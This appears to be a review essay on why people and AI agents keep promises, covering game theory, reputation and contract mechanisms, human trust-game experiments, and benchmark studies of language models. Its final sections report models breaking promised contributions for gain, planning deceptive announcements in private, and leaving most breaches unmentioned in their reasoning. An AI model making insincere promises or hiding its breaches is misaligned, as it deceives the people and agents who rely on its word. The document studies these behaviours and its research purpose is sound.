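In a round that both players know is the last, a selfish promiser has no future business to lose, so the truster stays out whatever happened earlier. The promiser therefore has nothing to lose in the second-to-last round either, so the truster should stay out of that one too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that, because of this backward induction, cooperation among self-interested players is often stable only if the game has no fixed end.

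### Agents with a built-in concern for reputation

Learning agents don't necessarily reach the cooperation that these models allow. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, compared 120 trained agents with 120 people in a video-game-like world called Clean Up. Groups of five collect apples from an orchard, but the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution. Anyone who leaves to clean the river helps the whole group but misses out on apples. In one condition, players could tell each other apart and see how much each had cleaned, while in the other they were largely anonymous.

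Both people and agents cleaned more when they could be identified, and their groups collected more apples. They also took turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories. The study's main purpose was to predict this pattern in people from the agents' training, and the prediction was correct.

But the agents cared about their reputation because the researchers had built that concern into their rewards. Selfish reinforcement learners usually fail in games like Clean Up, so McKee and colleagues added an intrinsic reward, which depends on how an agent acts and is separate from the game's payoff. It penalised an agent for cleaning less than the group average and, about fifteen times more weakly, for cleaning more. The study therefore shows that being identifiable can activate a concern for reputation, but not that a record of past behaviour is enough for agents without that concern.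 It also tested cooperation rather than promise-keeping, since no agent promised to clean anything.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

Reputation penalizes a breach through other people's later choices, whereas a contract can set the penalty directly. Suppose the players in the trust game agree in advance that a promiser who breaks its word pays the truster 5. Breaking the promise then leaves the promiser with 9 instead of 14, so even a selfish promiser prefers to keep it and get 10. The truster can't lose by relying on the promise, because if it is cheated, the payment leaves it with the same 5 it would have had by staying out.

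Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let reinforcement learning agents sign such contracts. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents based on their actions, and the rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In their prisoner's dilemma example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. When the contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player, both get −1.5 if only one defects. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

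"Get It in Writing" proves that if agents can see the full state of the game and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which they act rationally at each step maximises their total reward. This guarantee holds only when a single agent can propose contracts, and that agent can take the entire gain for itself, because the others have no reason to reject a contract that leaves them as well off as before.

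In experiments with 2, 4 and 8 agents, contracts raised total reward in the prisoner's dilemma to its maximum. Agents that had no contracts, or could only give each other gifts, ended up defecting. In more complicated worlds, including a version of Clean Up, ordinary training often settled on poor contracts. The researchers got better results by first training agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each one was worth, and then teaching them which to propose and accept.

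An enforcer can deter broken promises it can't see if breaking them affects something it can see. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, the die could hide a breach, but a contract could make the promiser pay whenever the truster got nothing. A promiser who kept the promise would pay one time in six, and one who broke it would pay every time, so any payment above 4.8 would make keeping the promise more profitable.

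Willis and colleagues propose a simpler kind of contract, in which agents transfer fixed shares of their future earnings to each other without specifying what anyone must do. If the two players in the trust game swapped 30% of their payoffs, the promiser would have 9.8 after breaking its promise and 10 after keeping it. The players wouldn't need to describe every possible breach in advance, but each would need to know what the other earned.

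In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), the agents bind their actions instead of their payoffs. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each chooses its action freely. During training, each agent takes into account how its proposal affects what the others will agree to.

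In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. A version of the method also did well in public goods games with up to ten agents, where the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single round offered a deal that benefited both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns.

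Zhu and colleagues also tried Christoffersen's method on their prisoner's dilemma, and the agents ended up defecting on each other. They attribute this to the lack of a suitable set of contracts and hand-written rules, which suggests that the earlier success depended partly on designers knowing which contracts would help.

None of these agents had to resist a temptation to break its word. Under Christoffersen's contracts, agents can take any action but get less reward for some, so "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract." Zhu's agents can't depart from a plan once everyone has committed to it. When no joint commitment was in force, their probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma fell to zero, so learning to use a commitment device had not made them any more inclined to cooperate without it.

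### Four mechanisms among language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared reputation and contracts directly, using language models that could read the rules of any game and play it. Earlier studies were narrower. For example, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had language models play the donation game, but each model played only with copies of itself and saw only the latest round of other players' histories.

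*CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each was told to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which two sellers undercut each other's prices, and a trust game. They first played without any help and then under four families of mechanisms:

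- **Repetition:** the same players met again and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players changed partners every round and could see each new partner's recent history. In a second version, they could also see the histories of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players could let a third party act for them. Its plan was public, and could be to cooperate only if everyone delegated.
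- **Contracts:** players could agree to payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version, and the players voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four families of mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish players, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that rely on them. For reputation, the version of the proof that rules out empty threats requires players to see the histories of past partners too. The proof doesn't rule out bad outcomes, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium.

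In the table, 0% means the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All four games | Trust game only | All four games, after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 89% | 99% |
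| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | 67% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, past partners' histories too | 23% | 43% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 81% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 78% | 100% |

Without a mechanism such as repetition, mediation or contracts, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With a mechanism in place, the models based most of their written reasoning on their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do, so they seem to have cooperated largely because it raised their payoffs. In a simulation of natural selection among the models, cooperation became more common under repetition, mediation and contracts, and less common without them. The simulation changed only the mix of models, without retraining any of them, so it doesn't show how training under these mechanisms would affect an individual model.

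Reputation sustained much less cooperation than is possible in theory. The models had an 80% chance of another round, which should have been more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the trust game, a second player who kept everything gained 10, but would have lost 24 on average if partners had never trusted it again. In some ways the models didn't respond to reputation as the theory assumes. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future makes a good record less valuable. The models also cooperated less when they could see past partners' histories, which the standing rule needs in order to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

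In the trust game, the two players share a total of 20 if the first player invests, whether the second player splits the money or keeps it all. If the first player doesn't invest, the total is 8. The averages in the table therefore reflect how often first players invested, and only indirectly whether second players could be trusted. The second players also made no promises, so all these figures concern cooperation rather than keeping promises. Contracts and mediators did involve binding agreements, but the models couldn't break them.

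Contracts also took some skill to write. For the trust game, Claude's proposals made cooperation a rational choice 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. The weaker proposals often didn't matter, because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble with mediation, where they often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a good mediator.

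### What these mechanisms leave to the agent

Reputation works only if somebody sees the breach or its effects and the agent keeps the same identity afterwards. An agent that can start again under a new name loses nothing when its old name becomes worthless. Trusters could respond by refusing to rely on any newcomer in its first round. An agent that changed its name would then lose 5, which is more than the 4 it gained from the breach, but every honest newcomer would lose the same 5. The problem is worse for software agents, which may be able to open new accounts with almost no money or effort. An agent can also keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it, so that its good record describes the previous model's behavior.

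Reputation also depends on information that is reliable enough for other agents to use. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. Players tended to ignore the information as it became unreliable.

Contracts need an enforcer that can establish what happened and collect the payment. An agent without its own money can't pay 5, so its owner would have to be liable. If an enforcer detects only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 8 to outweigh a gain of 4. The enforcer also has to keep its own commitment, even if a breaker offers it a bribe. A simple program that transfers the money automatically may be more reliable than an agent with its own interests, but it can act only on written conditions. Willis and colleagues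 point out that contracts over actions can be burdensome because they may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation. An agent that promises to look after a client's interests for a year will meet cases that no contract mentions.

A disposition to keep promises is most useful where these conditions fail, such as in a last round or when a breach will never be discovered. It can also make reputation work in earlier rounds. Suppose the trust game lasts two rounds and 60% of promisers are keepers. In the last round, a truster who can't tell keepers from breakers gets 6 on average by relying on the promiser, which is better than staying out. A breaker therefore has a reason to keep its first promise, so that the truster comes back for the second round. If the truster knew that every promiser was a breaker, it would stay out of the last round whatever happened in the first, and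 the breaker would have no reason to keep its first promise.

An inner disposition can help an agent keep promises even if it is too weak to do so alone. Suppose breaking a promise bothers an agent only as much as losing 2, which isn't enough to outweigh a gain of 4. If half of all breaches become known, this aversion lowers the minimum continuation probability at which the agent will keep its word from 0.62 to 0.44. A completely selfish agent would have the same threshold of 0.44 if its breaches were certain to be discovered.

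## Why do people keep promises that no one can enforce?

Economists can rule out reputation and contracts as reasons for keeping a promise by having strangers play a game once, anonymously and for real money. Many people keep their promises even then. Researchers still disagree about why, and about whether making a promise changes what people do or only shows what they were going to do anyway.

### What happens when players can write to each other

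Charness and Dufwenberg had students play their trust game once, with an anonymous partner. In one version, the second player could first write the truster a note saying anything they liked, while in another nobody could write. The second players chose whether to do the work without knowing whether the truster had relied on them, and their choice counted only if the truster had. This gave the researchers a decision from every second player, including those whose partners had not relied on them.

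In one variation, they raised the payoff for staying out from 5 to 7 dollars, so trusters had less to gain by relying on anyone. In a second, the truster wrote the note.

| Version | Truster relied | Second player did the work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes, staying out pays 5 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Second player can write, staying out pays 5 | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Truster can write, staying out pays 5 | 67% | 39% | 26% |
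| No notes, staying out pays 7 | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Second player can write, staying out pays 7 | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from second players made both sides more cooperative. Notes from trusters, who could ask for the work but not promise it, had no significant effect.

Charness and Dufwenberg then counted a second player's note as a promise if it stated an intention to do the work. Of the 91 second players who could write, 48 made a promise. Of these, 79% did the work, compared with 33% of the rest. Trusters relied on 79% of the promisers and 37% of the others.

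Some people cooperate without promising anything, so a high rate of cooperation among promisers means little unless it is compared with the rate among people who made no promise. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies of a similar game in which 79% and 90% of second players shared the money after a truster handed it over, though none had promised to. The paper also reports that fewer people honoured trust when the decision to trust was completely private.

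Privacy could matter for promises too. The die in Charness and Dufwenberg's game hid a broken promise from the truster, but not from the experimenter. *Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) reports that Deck and colleagues later ran the game under a double-blind procedure and got similar results, which suggests that the players were not simply trying to impress the experimenter.

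### Guilt, or a dislike of breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. A guilt-averse player's utility is their own payoff minus *g* times the other player's shortfall, where *g* measures how sensitive the player is to guilt. The shortfall is the amount the player thinks the other expects minus the amount the other gets, or zero if that difference is negative.

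Suppose the promiser in the trust game thinks the truster puts the probability of the work being done at *t*. The truster then expects 10*t* and gets nothing if the promiser breaks the promise. Breaking it is worth 14 − 10*gt* to the promiser and keeping it is worth 10, so the promiser keeps it if *gt* is greater than 0.4. On this account, a promise works by raising *t*. For example, a promiser with a *g* of 0.6 who thinks the truster is certain the work will be done would feel guilt equivalent to losing 6, and keeps the promise. If the same promiser thinks the truster sees only an even chance, the guilt is equivalent to losing 3, and the promiser takes the 14.

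In the rival account, people dislike the very act of breaking their word. A breach then makes the promiser worse off by a fixed amount, whatever the truster expected. If that amount is 6, the promiser keeps even a promise that nobody believed. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, calls this the commitment-based explanation and points out that the unpleasant feeling could be guilt in both accounts. They differ over what triggers it. Frank's theory, in which guilt makes a conscience useful, is compatible with either account.

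To test guilt aversion, Charness and Dufwenberg paid second players to guess what chance trusters had given them of doing the work. In the main version with notes, those who did the work guessed 73% on average, and those who didn't guessed 45%. Players who did the work guessed higher on average in all five versions, including the ones without promises.

They also argue that other common theories of fairness can't explain why notes matter. If people simply disliked unequal payoffs, a note would make no difference, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. If people wanted to repay kindness, a promise would make the promiser less likely to cooperate. A truster who believes the promise expects the promiser to take 10 when 14 is available, so trusting looks less generous than it would have without the promise.

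But the guesses fit the commitment-based account too. Someone who has already decided to do the work may assume that other people expect it, in which case the decision produces the belief rather than the reverse. When someone makes a promise, they give their word and also raise the truster's expectations, so an experimenter has to change one without the other to find out which matters.

### Switching partners after the promise

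Vanberg did this with 192 students in Jena. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and then a random draw picked one of them to decide whether to do the work, with the same payoffs of 10 and 14. There was no truster who could opt out. Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had exchanged with someone else. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so a promise they had received raised their expectations equally either way.

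If people keep promises to avoid disappointing expectations, they should treat a partner who received someone else's promise much as they treat one who received their own. The table shows what deciders who had made a promise did. The last column gives their guess, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the partner expected the work.

| Partner at the time of the decision | Did the work | Guessed expectation |
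|---|---|---|
| The person the decider had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner who had received someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Deciders thought that a partner they had promised and a new partner promised by someone else expected about the same, yet they did the work far more often for the partner they had promised. They also thought that new partners who had received a promise expected more than those who hadn't, but this made almost no difference to what they did. So people seem to feel bound to the person they made a promise to, but not bound to keep a stranger's promise just because someone is counting on it.

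Expectations may still affect whether people keep their own promises. Vanberg's experiment can't settle this because it varied expectations mainly among deciders who had made no promise to their current partner.

### Changing what the other person expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, held the promise fixed and varied the expectations. They had 280 students in Los Angeles play a trust game in which the second player might be unable to do the work. After the first player had decided to rely on the second, both learned whether the chance that the second player could do the work was five in six or one in six. Only the second player then learned whether the work was possible.

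This allows a comparison of how promisers who are able to keep their promise act when the truster has good reason to expect money and when the truster has little hope left of getting any. The promiser could do all, part or none of the work, giving the truster up to 12 dollars at a cost of up to 4.

Promisers gave an average of $7.08 when the truster had reason to be hopeful and $6.48 when not, a small but statistically reliable difference. Among players who had sent other messages or none, the difference was smaller and not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that guilt aversion is conditional, meaning that people care about disappointing an expectation if their own promise supports it. This would explain why Vanberg's deciders ignored the expectations that other people's promises had raised. Ederer and Stremitzer caution that their experiment was not designed to test this idea directly,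 since players chose whether to promise.

Promisers thought that the truster expected about 7.18 dollars in the hopeful case and 1.28 in the other, a difference of almost 6 dollars, but they gave only 60 cents less in the second case. Each player stated a choice for both cases, which may have encouraged some of them to make the two answers different, although Ederer and Stremitzer cite similar results from a study that avoided this. If expectations were the main reason for keeping a promise, most promisers should have stopped when the truster expected so little. Most of the motive must be something else, and Vanberg's results suggest that much of it is a dislike of breaking one's word to someone.

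### Do promises cause trustworthiness or reveal it?

Neither account is needed if trustworthy people are more likely to make promises. The 79% of promisers who did the work in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment might have done it without promising. Ismayilov's *Essays on promises, trust and disclosure* (2015) describes an experiment, run with the economist Jan Potters, that raises this possibility.

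An experiment in Tilburg used the same trust game with 130 pairs. The second player in each pair wrote a note to the truster, but there was a 50% chance that the truster would get a blank sheet instead. The second player learned which one the truster had received before deciding whether to do the work.

| | Truster got the note | Truster got a blank sheet |
|---|---|---|
| The note contained a promise | 54% did the work | 35% did the work |
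| The note contained no promise | 42% did the work | 14% did the work |

Promisers did the work more often even when the truster never saw their promise. In 2012, Ismayilov and Potters took this result, from 108 pairs, as evidence that people feel bound by a promise once they have written it. They then added a control group in which second players could write notes but not make promises. These players did the work at least as often, on average, as those who were free to promise. Ismayilov and Potters reversed their conclusion in the published article, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), arguing that promises don't make people trustworthy and that cooperators are just more likely to send them.

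This may not hold generally. In the original groups, second players did the work more often when their note reached the truster, whether or not it contained a promise. So any friendly contact may have helped, and players who couldn't promise could still be friendly. The control group shows only that people can do without promises when they have other ways to connect, not that promises have no effect. With only 130 pairs in the original groups, the comparison could also easily miss an effect of several percentage points.

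Selection also needs explaining. A promise costs nothing and makes trusters more willing to rely on the promiser, so a player who plans to take the 14 has good reason to make one. In the version of Charness and Dufwenberg's game where staying out paid 7, trusters relied on 67% of promisers and 28% of the others. A player who planned not to do the work therefore gave up about $2.70 on average by not promising. Yet 21 of the 25 players who made no promise in that version also chose not to do the work. Ismayilov and Potters (2012) similarly argued that this kind of selection makes sense only if some people dislike breaking promises. People who would rather stay silent than lie already show some of the disposition to keep promises whose existence is in question.

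Vanberg's experiment gives more direct evidence, because chance determined who got a new partner. Promisers did the work more often than non-promisers only when they were paired with the person they had promised. With new partners, promisers did the work 52% to 54% of the time and non-promisers 54% to 56%, so generosity alone doesn't explain the difference. Talking to the partner isn't enough to explain it either, since non-promisers who kept their original partner did the work 52% of the time. That last figure comes from only 75 decisions, though, and people who promised may have had warmer conversations to begin with.

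In *I'll Be There*, a field experiment, researchers changed how many people promised to come to a study by changing a few words in the email inviting them. Promising seemed to make people more likely to turn up, but the estimate was too imprecise to show by how much.

### Paying back money after a promise

The clearest evidence that promises change behaviour comes from online workers who had no partner to win over. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, offered 568 workers either a 5-cent bonus or a 15-cent bonus that required a promise to pay back 5 cents later. After some unrelated tasks, the researchers reminded the workers who had taken the 15 cents that they had promised to pay, and told them that nobody would force them to.

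Some workers typed "I promise" and others only clicked a button with the promise written out. A third group agreed to a request for the money that didn't use the word "promise". A comparison group could take the 15 cents and return 5 cents, or some other amount, if they liked.

| Group | Took 15 cents | Repaid, among those who took it | Took it and repaid, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed a promise | 84% | 95% | 80% |
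| Clicked on a promise | 88% | 94% | 83% |
| Agreed to a request | 92% | 74% | 68% |
| No promise or request | 94% | 33% | 31% |

Some workers turned down the larger bonus because they didn't want to promise, and they may have been the ones who would not have repaid. The last column mostly corrects for this by multiplying the other two, so that it counts everyone, including those who refused. Because a computer assigned workers to the groups at random, each group should have contained about the same share of honest people. About 80% took the money and repaid it when they had to promise, compared with 31% when nobody asked them to. Much of this difference comes from having agreed to a request at all, and the explicit promise adds roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

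Workers who kept their promise mostly said that they had made an agreement or were following a norm. Those who paid back less than 5 cents reported more negative feelings, but workers reported their feelings after deciding, so the result doesn't show that anyone kept a promise to avoid feeling bad. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) found in *Predictable and predictive emotions* that emotions after a trust game, including guilt, predicted who would later apologise and who would trust again. Some of guilt's effect on behaviour may therefore come after a promise is broken.

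People underestimate how much a promise affects what others do. Woike and Kanngiesser paid a new group of workers for accurate guesses about how many people would repay. The workers guessed that 58% of those who had typed a promise would repay, but 95% did. For the comparison group, they guessed 30%, close to the actual 33%. If people deciding whether to trust a promise are generally this pessimistic, they will stay out of many deals in which the other side would have kept its word.

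### Stakes and delay

Woike and Kanngiesser then raised the stakes tenfold with another 846 workers. Among workers who understood the task, 98% kept their promise when breaking it saved them 10 cents, and 89% did when it saved them a dollar. On these numbers, roughly one worker in eleven would keep a promise at the lower stakes but break it at the higher. Repayment in the comparison groups also fell, from 24% to 11%, so a promise made about the same difference at both levels.

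A dollar is still very little, and the result doesn't show what people would do for a thousand. Woike and Kanngiesser cite an earlier study by van den Assem and colleagues in which the size of the stakes did not affect promise-keeping in a social dilemma. In their own third study, they tried to reduce workers' concern for reputation and wish to please the researchers, and a majority still repaid. Across their three studies, 61% to 98% did.

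People also seem to keep promises for at least a few weeks. Ederer and Schneider (2018), in *The Persistent Power of Promises*, let players in a trust game exchange messages, then waited up to three weeks before the trusted players chose whether to honour that trust. Communication, mostly promises, raised trustworthiness by about 50% even after three weeks, and the delay made little difference.

### Should people have to promise?

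If promises help, an institution might require them, or charge for them so that only serious people make them. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) compared these rules in an online experiment with 3,003 people in the United States.

The study used a centipede game, in which five players choose in turn whether to end the game or pass it on. If the first player ends it, that player gets 10 points and everyone else gets 5. The reward for ending the game rises by 10 at each step, so the fifth player can take 50. If all five pass, they get 30 each. The last player therefore gains 20 points by ending the game rather than passing, and earlier players who see this coming may end it first.

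Players in one group could not communicate. In a second group, every player after the first had to tell the player before them either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". In a third group, players could also say nothing, and in a fourth, sending a message cost 5 points.

Mandatory promises substantially increased cooperation, and more groups reached the end. Players could have met the requirement by promising to take, but many promised to pass, and most of them did. When promises were optional, many players said nothing, and cooperation was not significantly higher than without communication. The fee reduced the number of promises further. Casal and colleagues had expected a voluntary or paid promise to carry more weight than a compulsory one, but players who promised to pass kept that promise at similar rates under all three rules. The rules affected cooperation mainly by changing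 how many people promised.

By contrast, an earlier study by Ismayilov and Potters (2017) found that promises requested by a third party did less to increase cooperation than voluntary ones. They discuss two possible reasons: people feel less bound by a promise they were pushed into, and nobody believes such a promise. Compulsory promises may therefore be weaker in some settings but still do more good overall if they lead enough additional people to promise.

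The centipede experiment only partly measures whether people keep promises when breaking them pays. If everyone else passes, the second player loses 10 points by ending the game and the third breaks even. Only the fourth and fifth gain by breaking a promise to pass. Players who receive a promise also have more reason to pass, because they can expect the game to continue. The requirement clearly increased cooperation, but some of the increase probably came from this reassurance rather than from people resisting an incentive to break their word.

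### What to look for in a trained agent

People differ greatly in how they respond to a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated sensitivity to guilt for 104 of their players. Slightly under half showed none, about a quarter were so sensitive that they gave roughly what they thought the truster expected, and the rest weighed guilt against money. An average rate of promise-keeping doesn't show these differences. If an AI agent keeps 75% of its promises, an experimenter should check whether it breaks the rest at random or always in one kind of situation. This matters more for software than for people, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them may break their promises in the same circumstances.

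In most of the experiments, people could gain only a few dollars by breaking a promise, so tests of an agent should go well beyond that, raising the gain step by step until the agent breaks its promise.

Researchers could test whether an agent has learned to avoid breaking promises or only to avoid disappointing others by changing what its partner expects. An agent that has learned to avoid breaking promises would keep its word even to a partner who doubted it. An agent trained to avoid disappointing others could break a promise whenever its partner sounded doubtful, and might learn to lower its partners' expectations first. Low trust could then sustain itself, because partners who expect little give such an agent little reason to keep its word.

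A high rate of promise-keeping doesn't show that promises affect the agent, because it may promise only what it was going to do anyway. Experimenters can't easily assign promises to people at random, but they can insert a promise into a language model's conversation history and compare its behaviour with and without it. However, the model might treat a promise it didn't choose to make as less binding, as people may when they are pushed into one. Vanberg's method avoids this problem by having the model make its own promise. Chance then decides whether it deals with the partner who received that promise or with one who received the same promise from another agent. If the model does the promised work equally often for both, its own promise has made no difference.

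## Do current language models keep their promises?

A simple way to test whether a language model keeps promises is to tell it that it has made one and see what it does. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues did roughly this with nine models. Each prompt gave the rules of a game, named the action that the model had "publicly announced", and summarised what the other players had announced. The model then chose its real action, and the game ended. Groups had three to five players, and there were six games:

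- **Public goods:** each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally.
- **Diner's Dilemma:** diners who split the bill equally each order a cheap dish or an expensive one.
- **Fishing:** each player catches up to 5 fish, but everyone gets nothing if the catch averages more than 3 per player.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. If somebody does, volunteers get nothing and the others get 1 each.
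- **El Farol Bar:** going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and costs 5 otherwise. Staying at home pays nothing.
- **Weakest link:** effort is costly, and everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least.

### When breaking an announcement pays

The average departure rate of 56.6% includes departures that lowered the model's own payoff, so it doesn't show how often models break a promise when they would gain from it. The public goods game shows this better. With three players, each token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, but the contributor gets back only 0.5. A player who promises 5 tokens and gives nothing gains 2.5 compared with keeping the promise, and each of the other players loses 2.5.

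Five-sixths of the announcements in this game promised a contribution. The middle column below is each model's rate of departure divided by that share. It shows how often the model gave less than it had announced when it had promised a contribution. The last column shows how often the model broke an announcement, in any game, without acknowledging it.

| Model | Departures, all games | Broke a promised contribution | Breaches not acknowledged |
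|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 100% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 99% | 42% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 45% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 35% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% | 70% |

Four models broke essentially every announcement that they could profit from breaking. An agent that ignored its announcement and always kept its tokens would have done the same, so there is no sign that the announcements restrained these models. This can't be seen in the overall rates. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both departed from 57% of their announcements, but Claude made almost half of the contributions it promised and Qwen made none.

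Qwen3-30B appeared to keep its promises perfectly in this game, but it may have just been repeating the number in its prompt. In the weakest-link game, it also stuck to its announcement about 95% of the time, even though in most cases changing its number would have raised its own payoff and hurt nobody.

Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by who gains. When a model could raise its own payoff by breaking a promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. They conclude that most models are more willing to take a harmless gain than to exploit others. But the design of the games explains much of this difference. In the weakest-link game, a model that could gain by breaking its promise and harming the group could always gain more by breaking it in a way that harmed nobody, so even a completely selfish agent would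 avoid the harmful option. In the public goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, where every profitable broken promise hurts other players, the models took 66% and 76% of their opportunities respectively, about as often as they took harmless gains.

The remaining departures didn't benefit the model. Models departed from their announcements in 27.7% of the cases where doing so would help the group but not themselves, mostly by catching fewer fish than announced when the lake was about to collapse. They also departed in 19.3% of the cases where doing so would help neither themselves nor the group. Some of these departures look like arithmetic mistakes, and others like failed gambles, as when a model decided not to volunteer after all and nobody else had offered to.

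### Breaches that go unmentioned

The models gave a brief reason for each choice, and Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasons behind 20,428 breaches. In about half of the breaches, the model didn't mention its announcement. In one case, GPT-5-nano announced that it would catch one fish, then caught five and explained only that the lake could sustain it. In about one in six breaches, the model used words such as "lie" or "betray", or reasoned strategically about the announcement.

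Unacknowledged breaches make up 54% of all breaches by the paper's counts, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano account for much of the total. The paper describes such breaches as the norm for most models, but they are more than half of breaches in only four of the nine. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

### What an assigned announcement can't show

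The main weakness of this experiment is that the models hadn't made the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. But people in Vanberg's experiment did little to honour somebody else's promises, and a model might similarly treat an assigned announcement as not binding. Also, many people who plan to take the money avoid promising, which these models couldn't do.

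The prompts made breaking an announcement easier in two other ways. They told each model that its goal was to maximise its final payout, which comes close to an instruction to break any promise that would reduce it. They also described the model as having announced an action rather than promised it. The results therefore show that a stated intention does little to restrain a model told to maximise its payoff, but they are weaker evidence about what models do after making a promise.

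### When models make their own announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues avoided the first problem by letting models write their own announcements. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each run, five copies of one model played one of the same six games for ten rounds. They did 20 runs for each model and game.

In each round, the agents privately planned what to do and what to tell the others. They then took turns announcing what they would do, so each could see the earlier announcements. Next, each agent privately chose its action. After the round, the agents learned what the others had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings were included in the next round's prompt.

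The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The rates of broken promises range from 0% for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar game, and no model was reliable or unreliable in every game. Of the three models, Llama broke its promises least often in the fishing game and most often in the other five. A buyer who tested Llama on one kind of task would learn very little about how it behaves on another.

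Claude kept every promise, but a thoroughly selfish agent would have done the same. All five agents announced the maximum effort of 5 and made that effort, which earned them 5 each. An agent that dropped to 4 would have earned only 4, so the announcement was self-committing, like Susan's choice of restaurant.

### Lies, more than changes of mind

Because the agents wrote private plans, Shi and colleagues could check whether each breach was planned. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of breaches were already in the agent's plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, the figure was above 98% for every model. Agents that broke a promise had usually intended to break it from the start, rather than promising sincerely and then giving in to temptation.

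Agents did what they announced about 83% of the time when the announcement matched their private plan, but only about 10% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that the main problem is insincere promises, which training for honesty might reduce. But it doesn't show that the models would keep sincere promises when tempted to break them, because agents often had nothing to gain by changing their minds. The private plans are also text generated by the model, and may not reflect what determines its choice.

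In his master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) suggests that the procedure itself encouraged planned deception. In its planning stage, agents answered separate questions about what they would do and what they would say, which draws attention to the possibility that the answers could differ. The one-shot experiment had no such stage, and most breaches in it went unacknowledged.

GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the clearest exception, with only 4.5% of its breaches appearing in its plans. Shi argues that it sincerely announced it would volunteer, saw that others had announced the same, and decided it was no longer needed. This does no harm unless the whole group does it. In the first round of the same game, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents announced they would volunteer. None of them did, and every agent lost 5.

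### Keeping promises or making fewer of them

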